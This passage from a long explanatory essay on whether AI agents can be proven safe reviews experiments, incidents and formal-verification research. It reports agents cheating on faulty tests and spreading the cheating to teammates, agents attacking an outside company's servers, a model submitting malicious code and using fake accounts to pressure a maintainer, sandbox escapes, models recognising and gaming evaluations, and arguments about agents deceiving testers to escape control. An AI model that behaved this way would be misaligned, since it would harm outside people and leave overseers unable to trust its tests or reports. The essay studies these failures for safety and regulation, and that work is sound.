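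### Cheating that spreads between agents

Unlike an investigation after the event, an experiment can rerun the event with one detail changed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

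Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Under the instructions, the agent could not give the tests any special treatment and had to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by failing the faulty test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code that deliberately produced the wrong answer. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work.

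Only 7 per cent of Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94 per cent cheated when the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. Even without an example, 33 per cent of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

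Catching cheats only partly stopped cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

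Fixing agents after release is harder because a fault in one agent may spread to others before anyone finds it. But other results suggest that repair can work if it is quick. When nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, and two warnings from honest teammates reduced that number to 2. Once a cheat had been accepted, a warning was much less effective, and 82 per cent still cheated. Replacing the agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

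The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This is evidence against any claim that current training methods inevitably produce agents that cheat in this way. But this is one model in one setting, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

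Vaid's explanation is that an accepted cheat shows agents what the group tolerates, as it would among people, and may also give them a method that works. Neither effect requires an agent to want power or survival. The experiments were limited, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

### How far this is from catastrophe

Together, the July incident and Vaid's experiments show that some current agents break explicit rules to get a passing mark, and do so more readily alongside other agents. In July, their rule-breaking also harmed an outside organisation. Misaligned agents are therefore not purely speculative.

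The July attack is not evidence that agents would try to take control from people, or that they could. The agents were pursuing a goal that ended with the test, and their attack faded when their runs stopped. The investigation's scope did not include whether they would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Earlier in the year, METR assessed agents inside four leading companies. It found that the agents could plausibly start small operations without permission but could not make those operations withstand a determined effort to shut them down, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. That finding may not hold for newer models.

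Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months before, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Mother Jones reported. The judgement deserves attention because Cotra had seen more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI, but it is a personal impression, and nobody has established what steps would lead to a takeover. In the expected-loss comparison, the year's evidence raises the probability of serious misbehaviour a good deal. It is much less informative about the probability of an irreversible disaster, which matters most to the case for withholding agents.

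The agents' trivial motive can support either side of the debate. It is reassuring that they were pursuing a score rather than power, but a score was enough to lead 700 of them to attack another company's servers.

### What a ban on deployment would have changed

The break-in happened before release. OpenAI attributes it mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test. A rule against selling unproven agents would not have applied. A rule that let developers build agents and study them in confinement until they had proof of safety would also have allowed the test, in which the confinement failed.

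A strict deployment rule could even increase this kind of risk. To gather evidence of safety, developers would run more tests on agents not yet shown to be safe, and some of those tests would have to give the agents dangerous tasks. Some LessWrong commenters suggested a simpler remedy for part of the problem. They blamed the impossible tasks for pushing agents towards cheating and wanted OpenAI to retire the test. That might well have prevented this incident, but it would have left the agents' readiness to cheat undiscovered.

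The case still gives some support to withholding. OpenAI found out how its research model behaved before any customer had it, and then deactivated the model. It could not have deactivated an open-weight model after release. However, about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking for the test, and Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A regulator would therefore need to judge the model together with its safeguards, which can differ between the test and the product.

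A rule that covered the July incident would have to set conditions for testing as well as release, including evidence that the test environment can contain the agents. Bengio's September proposal to the Security Council goes further and starts with training. One reason to start there is that OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before the incident.

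## Can testing show that an agent is safe?

A rule requiring developers to show that their agents are safe would rely first on tests, because companies already run them and regulators can repeat them. Tests can reveal that an agent is dangerous, but whether they can also show that it is safe depends on how many trials testers run and whether the agent behaves the same way outside the test. For very capable agents, it also depends on whether anyone can run a realistic test without endangering people.

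### How companies test agents now

Capability tests measure what an agent could do if it tried, such as break into a computer network. Propensity tests measure what it chooses to do when breaking a rule would help. A tester might check the propensities of the web shop's agent by leaving the owner's bank password in a file on a copy of the site and watching whether the agent uses it.

Developers publish long reports on these tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on the model of that name, has sections on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, getting the model to show its full abilities, and testing by outsiders. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model could complete most of the tasks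 only by escaping from it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, also tested the model before release.

Outside evaluators usually see less than the company does. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviews Anthropic's safety document for the model and suspects that the evaluator METR could run few tests and relied on near-anecdotal evidence. METR also worked with an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

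Passing a test therefore shows only that the testers did not see one version of a model, with one scaffold and one set of tools, do a particular thing in the situations they thought to test.

### Three million clean trials

Suppose the web shop's agent has an unknown chance *p* of ruining the business on any one job. If the jobs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

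(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when *p* is small, *n* × *p* ≈ 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

After 300 jobs without a failure, a tester can put the agent's failure rate below 1 per cent. Putting it below one in a million takes about three million such jobs. Even then, if customers gave the agent a million jobs a year, it could ruin nearly one business a year.

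One copy of the agent would take about 340 years to do three million one-hour jobs, but 10,000 copies could finish them in under two weeks. A rich company would therefore find it easier to supply the computing time than to invent three million different situations. Suppose the testers write 300 scenarios and run each 10,000 times. If the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, they have only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 per cent instead of one in a million.

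A single failure in three million jobs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million. If the developer retrains the agent to remove the fault, the count arguably starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different agent. Companies that release a new model every few months would have to keep repeating the trials.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and caught all five cheating. When asked, the models named their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. A tester who catches only half of all failures needs twice as many clean trials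 for the same bound, or six million.

Even a perfect record on three million test jobs is evidence only about similar jobs. Suppose the agent always destroys the customer records when a shop has no backup, but every shop in the test had one, so the agent never failed. If one job in 10,000 in real use is at a shop without a backup, the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times the one-in-a-million bound. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the fault, but they would make the testers more confident in a bound that is too low.

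In Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, for example, a tester who ran the agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. Criminals make the problem worse, because anyone who finds a rare input that makes an agent misbehave can use it repeatedly.

### Agents that notice the test

Testers can narrow the gap by copying real use more closely, but this is harder when the agent can tell a test from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains that a model with this awareness might deliberately do badly on a capability test, or behave well on a propensity test, so that its developers will release it or leave its goals unchanged.

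Some invented figures show how much an agent's ability to recognise a test could weaken it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent has a dangerous goal. A safe agent would pass the test 99 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. After a pass, the regulator should lower its estimate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. But if a dangerous agent could recognise the test and pass it 95 per cent of the time, the estimate after a pass would still be 9.6 per cent, and the regulator would have learned almost nothing. Redwood Research argues that if a model is good enough at evading detection, its developers should not expect to catch it even if it is misaligned.

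In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), attributes the finding to AISI. The figure does not show how often the model was sure it was being tested, how often it acted on the suspicion, or how often it wonders the same thing during real work. If it is equally suspicious during real work, and suspicion makes it behave well, its good behaviour would carry over. The dangerous case is a model that can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each.

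Anthropic has tried to measure whether treating a situation as a test changes what a model does. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. According to a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

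Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its conclusions. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. According to Help Net Security, it also drew on other evidence, including monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot work out how far to discount the good results.

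Recognising a test could make a model behave better or worse. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would "generally behave unusually well" after noticing a test, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. But a model may also behave worse if it decides that the situation isn't real, much as people do things in video games that they would never do in real life. Testers have tried to find out which effect occurs by suppressing the model's internal signs of test recognition and rerunning the tests. When Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, its behaviour got slightly worse.

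Models can recognise a test without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos Preview recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. It also reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that evaluation awareness in Google's model is much higher than before, and that its effect is unclear. The post quotes Argon deciding against a hidden attack on a piece of software because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon behaved well in this case, but its reason would not apply if no researcher were watching.

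### Tests can still show improvement

Anthropic's sandbox results suggest that models' awareness of being tested has not made tests worthless, because the tests still distinguish one model from another. The company counted how often each model used passwords or files outside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1 per cent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

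The gap between the last two is too small to be meaningful in a test of this size, but the fall from 39 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. Better training might have caused it, or newer models might have recognised the test more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about a similar improvement that followed a serious incident with Mythos 5.

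Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same awareness score in Anthropic's audits, 36 and 35 per cent, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox less than a sixth as often. Awareness as Anthropic measures it therefore seems unlikely to account for most of that difference. This is only a rough check, because the audits were separate from the sandbox tests and a model could be more suspicious in the sandbox.

The improved rate also falls well short of "proven safe". The model tried to use something it should have left alone in about 56 of 1,800 scenarios, or 3.1 per cent. Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke this, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but the test cannot show how much lower.

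### The argument of Cohen and colleagues

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that for some future agents no amount of testing would be enough. Their three-page article appeared in the journal Science, and Bengio is a co-author, along with the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents, which plan over long horizons and, above some level of skill, plan better than people do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

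- A sufficiently capable long-term planning agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people might otherwise change its goal or stop it.
- Such an agent can judge whether an attempt would succeed, and will behave well while it would not.
- If a test gives the agent no real chance to escape control, a dangerous agent therefore passes it just as a safe one does.
- If a test does give the agent a real chance, a dangerous agent may take it, and the testers may be unable to stop it.

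No test of such an agent can therefore be both safe and informative. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

A far more capable successor to the web shop's agent might have a goal that extends over ten years. On a sealed copy of the site, it would gain nothing by seizing the payment system, so it would repair the bug and wait. On the live site, with access to real money and the internet, seizing the payment system might help it reach its goal. The developers would then find out whether it was dangerous only after it was live, when it was hardest to stop.

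This is stricter than Bengio's "unless proven safe" because it would forbid building the agent at all. The reason also differs from the statistical one, since three million clean trials would not help if the agent behaved well in all of them for the same single reason.

### Does the argument cover today's agents?

The dilemma depends on the agent being able to tell a real opportunity from a fake one. A fake opportunity that convinced the agent would be harmless and informative, just as police can learn about a burglar from a house they have filled with cameras. Evaluation awareness makes agents harder to fool, but current agents are far from perfect at judging what is real.

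In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

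AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

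Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones and misbehaved where its testers could see it. An agent of the kind Cohen and colleagues describe would have recognised the real internet and misbehaved only if it expected to get away with it. The test of Mythos 5 was dangerous but informative, and people could stop the agent. In its strict form, Cohen and colleagues' argument is limited to "sufficiently capable" agents and does not cover agents like Mythos 5.

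The incident does show that testers already have to choose between safety and realism. UK AISI no longer switches on internet access by default in its hacking tests, and it now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. That rule is sensible for a laboratory, but it makes the tests less like real use. Sealing the environment can also fail. Anthropic found four incidents in which an outside partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected it to the internet.

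Nobody knows how capable an agent has to be before the argument applies to it. An agent that had just become able to hide its intentions would look like one that had just become safer, because both would stop failing tests. Developers therefore have reason to investigate a sudden run of good results as carefully as a run of bad ones.

### Staged trials and looking inside

Developers can test an agent in stages between a sealed environment and full release. They can let it repair one shop's site, then ten, then a thousand, and give it access to payments only later. Each stage limits the possible harm and tests the agent in real situations, which also helps with the statistical problem of tests that differ from use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on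 staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

Staged trials are good at finding faults that an agent does not hide. If an agent mishandles refunds, a trial in the first ten shops will probably reveal it. Trials work less well against the patient planner in the argument, which would behave well at every stage until it had enough access to succeed, so its record would be best just before it became most dangerous. Developers could stop before that stage and permanently limit the agent's access. They would then be relying on the limits rather than on its good behaviour, and would need to be confident that an agent better at planning than they are could not get around those limits.

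Inspecting a model's internal workings addresses the dilemma more directly, because it does not require giving the agent an opportunity to cause harm. If researchers could read an agent's goals from its network, they could examine it while it was cut off from the world. Current methods can already find things that behaviour does not reveal. They revealed that Mythos Preview had recognised tests without saying so, and in Mythos 5, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware it was breaking the rules while it did so.

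These methods are still far from producing a complete list of a model's goals. Researchers mostly look for specific internal states they have already thought of, and an AI judge interprets the results. A finding that a model shows no sign of planning to deceive is only as reliable as the method's ability to detect such a plan, and developers have no confirmed case of a highly capable scheming agent to calibrate the method on. They can deliberately train models to deceive and check whether the tools catch them, but a plan that arose unintentionally might look different inside the network.

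The argument therefore gives a strong reason not to rely on behavioural tests for very capable planners. Its conclusion that nobody should build such planners also depends on the assumption that no other evidence would be good enough. Inspection does not yet provide good enough evidence, but it or a mathematical proof could. A permanent ban on building these planners would make it harder to find out whether either method can work, although researchers could still develop both on weaker systems.

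### Ruling systems out, and ruling in weak ones

Failing a test is usually better evidence than passing one. An agent with a dangerous goal has reasons to fake a pass, but few agents would have reason to fake misbehaviour. A developer can also act on a failure without running millions of trials. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its own tests found problems. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

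Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting a failure as important evidence of misalignment even if the developer argues that the model knew it was in a simulation. A model can be wrong about that, as when Mythos 5 attacked real people it believed were simulated.

Tests can also support the release of an agent that is too weak to do serious damage. If the web shop's agent cannot get out of its sandbox even when skilled testers help it try, the developer does not need to know what it would do outside. This is the inability argument in a safety case. The developer still needs some assurance that the agent is not hiding its abilities, so Redwood Research proposes measuring the skills it would need to fool its testers, such as noticing a test, acting covertly and controlling what its written reasoning reveals. An agent that is poor at all of them probably could not fake its results. This measurement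 is partly circular, because an agent good at hiding its abilities might hide these too, but it is reasonable for small systems that also do badly at all related tasks.

This way of clearing agents becomes harder to use as they improve. Anthropic updates its risk argument with each model by stating what has changed since the last one. It found that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert abilities than before, but not strong enough to invalidate the argument. The blogger thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that a company that considers only one small change at a time may keep using an argument after it stops being believable.

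## Can an agent's safety be proved mathematically?

A mathematical proof can cover cases that no tester tried. Formal verification is proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers already use it on chips, aircraft controllers and parts of operating systems. With an AI agent, the main difficulty is stating the requirement.

### A program that can never overspend

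Suppose the web shop gives a second agent the job of paying suppliers' invoices, and the owner wants to be certain that it never pays out more than £1,000 in a day. The agent cannot move money itself. It sends each request to a short program, the payment gate, which keeps a running total that starts at zero every morning. The gate follows two rules:

- If the amount is above zero, and the total plus the amount is no more than £1,000, pay it and add it to the total.
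- Otherwise, pay nothing and leave the total alone.

The total must never exceed £1,000. In the morning it is zero, which is within the limit. If the total is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards, because the gate either checks that the new total is within the limit or keeps the old one. The total is therefore within the limit after the first request, after the second, and so on. This proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including those no tester would think of, however clever or malicious the agent is.

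The proof depends on its assumptions, one of which is that amounts behave like ordinary whole numbers. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and a sum above this can wrap round to a negative number. If the total is £900 and the agent requests £2,147,483,000, the sum comes out negative, which is below £1,000, so the gate pays. Two simultaneous requests could also exceed the limit if the gate compares both with the old total before adding either. Engineers can close the first gap by proving the requirement for the compiled machine code, where numbers have their real size, and the second by including overlapping requests in the proof, but both changes make the proof longer.

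A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. Finding the proof may take years, but because the checking is mechanical, the agent's owner does not have to trust whoever found it.

### World model, specification and verifier

In a 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

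For the invoice agent, the bank is easy to model. The bank publishes its rules, and an instruction with an amount and an account number moves that amount to that account. People are much harder to model. An email announcing a supplier's new bank details may come from the supplier or from a thief, and nobody has an equation that can tell which.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, so that the verifier has to show that the specification holds whatever people do. Because this approach assumes the worst of people, it can prove only modest requirements. The shop's model, for example, could allow anyone to send any email at any time. A gate that allows payments only to accounts on a list approved by the owner would pass, because no email can change the list. But a requirement to pay only for goods that had really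 arrived could be met only by paying nobody, because any delivery note might be forged.

Specifications have a similar limit. Developers can easily specify that the daily total must stay under £1,000, that every account must be on the list and that the gate must not pay the same invoice number twice, because the software has all the information needed to check these rules. "Pay only what the shop owes" is harder to specify, since what the shop owes depends on contracts, deliveries and sometimes court rulings. A developer might instead require every payment to match a purchase order. An agent rewarded for getting invoices paid might then discover that it can satisfy this rule by creating purchase orders itself. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so once a capable system optimises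 for it.

They also point out that a requirement for a whole system can be simpler than one for its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone, even though they cannot formally define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Similarly, the owner can set a spending limit without defining what an invoice looks like.

Verifying the gate is routine, but the neural network inside the agent is far harder to verify because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The framework can avoid this problem because it does not require anyone to understand the network. If the network can only propose payments and a verified gate decides which ones go through, the guarantee comes from the gate.

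### From certainty to a probability

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade what a verifier can deliver. For the invoice agent, the main grades would look like this, from strongest to weakest:

- A proof for every case: no sequence of requests makes the gate pay out more than £1,000 in a day.
- A proved bound on a probability: given the world model, the chance of paying a thief this year is at most one in 10,000.
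- An estimate that improves with computing time: it would eventually approach the right bound, but nobody knows how close it is now.
- Test results: the agent paid no thieves in 3,000 trial invoices.

For a strong guarantee, they want one of the first two, or an estimate whose remaining error has a known limit. They also want collective deliberation to set the tolerated level of risk, which no verifier can supply.

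Engineers can often calculate a limit on how likely a system is to fail from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent checks each miss one forged invoice in 1,000, both will miss the same forgery only once in a million. But if both checks are language models trained on much the same text, a clever forgery may get past both, and the true rate could be close to one in 1,000. The one-in-a-million figure depends on the checks being independent, which is an empirical question.

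The world model may also be wrong. Suppose the chance that it is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the system should then meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *ε* is one in 1,000, this gives about 90 per cent over 100 payments but only 37 per cent over 1,000. The agent may do better, since not every error in the model leads to harm, but this is no longer guaranteed. To keep the figure at 99 per cent over 1,000 payments, *ε* has to be about one in 100,000. Developers cannot prove a value for *ε* and have to estimate it from experience, which brings back the limits of testing that the proof was supposed to avoid.

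### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Dalrymple and colleagues consider guaranteed safety a promising line of research. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, go much further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), calling it "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

Proponents of mathematical proof start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation and can be done by a short program, such as one they mention that has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore ask an AI they do not trust to design a system and prove it safe, then check the proof on a simple machine they do trust.

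Tegmark and Omohundro also propose building agents by having neural networks discover how to do a task, then using AI tools to turn the discovery into ordinary program code that carries a proof of its own safety. Chips would run only code with such a proof. This would enforce "unless proven safe" in hardware, and they compare it to the approval of new drugs. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify.

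The shop would then use a language model to write its invoice program but not to process the invoices. That could work for electronic invoices in a standard format. It is less clear that ordinary code could process a scanned letter disputing a late fee, which is the sort of case that makes a language model useful. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. If so, the method would work best on the most powerful systems, but nobody has established this.

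The claim that proof is "the only path" is close to true by definition if control has to be guaranteed, because a guarantee this strong has to be a proof. The claim that anything weaker will fail is disputed. Tegmark and Omohundro think that malicious AI will very likely find and exploit the weakness in any system that has no proof of safety. That is plausible for software that skilled attackers can probe repeatedly. It is less convincing as a general rule, since people rely on many drugs and bridges that nobody has mathematically proved safe, and they want a low failure rate from these. An agent could also be safe without anyone having found a proof.

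### Proofs about symbols, harms in the world

Critics concerned with practical verification object that a proof is about symbols rather than the world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but a faulty transistor could still have ended the mission because their proof covered only the program. Likewise, the shop's proof is about a number called the total, and it protects the owner's money only if the bank's software and the computer behave as the proof's model of them assumes.

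The harms people fear most are also the hardest to model, because they depend on how bodies, minds and societies work. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on people over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell that researchers had chosen for its simplicity.

Predicting the effects of an agent's actions requires facts about the current state of the world as well as the laws of nature. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not provide. They would infer those facts from data and allow for the uncertainty. The critics reply that measuring the facts may be the hardest part. A 2024 map of one cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of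 data.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. They argue that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, so are sufficiently accurate models of the world. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety model has to cover every way things could go wrong. The AI's own model of the world may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

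Another objection is that a customer who receives a proof about an online AI system cannot tell whether it applies to the system that is answering. Anthropic and several partners have since built a tool that partly solves this problem by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, takes about 17 seconds. Producing it has an overhead of about 72 times per processor compared with running the model normally. A regulator could use such a tool to confirm that a company is running the model the regulator examined, but not that the model is safe.

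Defenders of the approach reply that they can prove something useful about a DNA synthesiser without simulating a human body, and that nobody should aim for the kind of proof the critics object to. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of narrower properties to prove: that a synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens, that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, and that AI chips work only in one place or for a limited time.

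This is a good defence of formal verification, but it gives up much of the stronger claim. A synthesiser that rejects every listed pathogen could still make a new one. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of biochemical AI that would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", a broad property that the critics think nobody can prove. The narrower aim has support among security specialists. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needs. Formal verification to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission, came ninth in importance.

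### What the impossibility results rule out

Some researchers have looked for limits that would remain even if modelling the world were easy. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) represents an agent as a rule that determines the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and a standard of good behaviour as a set of acceptable histories. Jilk assumes that the standard rules out some histories and always leaves the agent at least one acceptable action. Under those conditions, no computer program can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether it meets the standard.

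Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953, implies that no general method can determine for every agent whether it will overspend. For example, an invoice agent could run another program first and empty the bank account if that program ever finishes. To know whether this agent overspends, a verifier has to know whether the other program finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can answer that question for all programs.

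Rice's theorem rules out a universal safety checker, but it does not rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. An agent that never acts meets the spending limit, as does any agent that can pay only through the gate. A regulator could also refuse every agent whose developer had not supplied a proof. This would reject some safe agents, but no unsafe agent would be approved on the basis of a false proof. The theorem is therefore compatible with a rule that places the burden of proof on the developer.

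Jilk accepts that developers can prove properties of individual agents but expects this to be laborious, because they would need a new proof for every change to an agent's code. Jilk instead suggests a filter, a separate program that checks each proposed action and allows only those that comply with the rules. The filter would be much easier to verify than the agent, and it would not change when the agent learned something new.

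The rules would also have to stop the agent from tampering with the filter or building another agent without one. To permit only safe successors, the filter would have to judge whether arbitrary programs are safe, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible in general. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same filter, but is not sure that a program could always tell whether an agent had installed the filter properly. This problem matters more for an agent that writes software than for one that can only request payments.

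Jilk's other conclusion is broader and rests on an argument about physics and people instead of a theorem. Jilk argues that guarantees about the physical effects of an agent's actions are "completely ruled out" because they would require a complete model of the physical world. Later critics of guaranteed safe AI agree. The conclusion excludes certainty but still allows a probability bound that depends on stated assumptions, which is mostly what Dalrymple and colleagues ask for.

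A newer result relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million random digits have a much higher complexity than a million zeros, because a very short program can print the zeros, but there is usually no shorter way to produce the random digits than to list them. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one string. The theorem is that any fixed verifier that never proves a falsehood has a level of complexity above which it cannot prove statements of the form "this string complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than *n*".

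If a verifier could prove that a particular string has no description shorter than 1 billion bits, someone could write a program that searches through all the verifier's proofs until it finds one of this kind, and then prints the string. That program might be 100,000 bits long, plus about 30 bits to write down the number 1 billion. The string would then have a description of about 100,030 bits, which contradicts the proof.

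Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. The proof does not support a conclusion this broad, because its contradiction comes entirely from the claim about complexity. The shop's gate can read the amount on an invoice and confirm that it is below £1,000, even if a billion random digits are attached. It cannot always prove that the digits are random, but the owner does not need to know that. The result therefore does not prevent developers from certifying actions one at a time against a rule that a program can check. Hasan also recommends this, proposing that each output carry its own proof.

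### Proofs have become cheap

A more practical objection used to be that verification took too much work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The effort was worthwhile for some users, because verified components that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. But few software companies could spend years on each small program.

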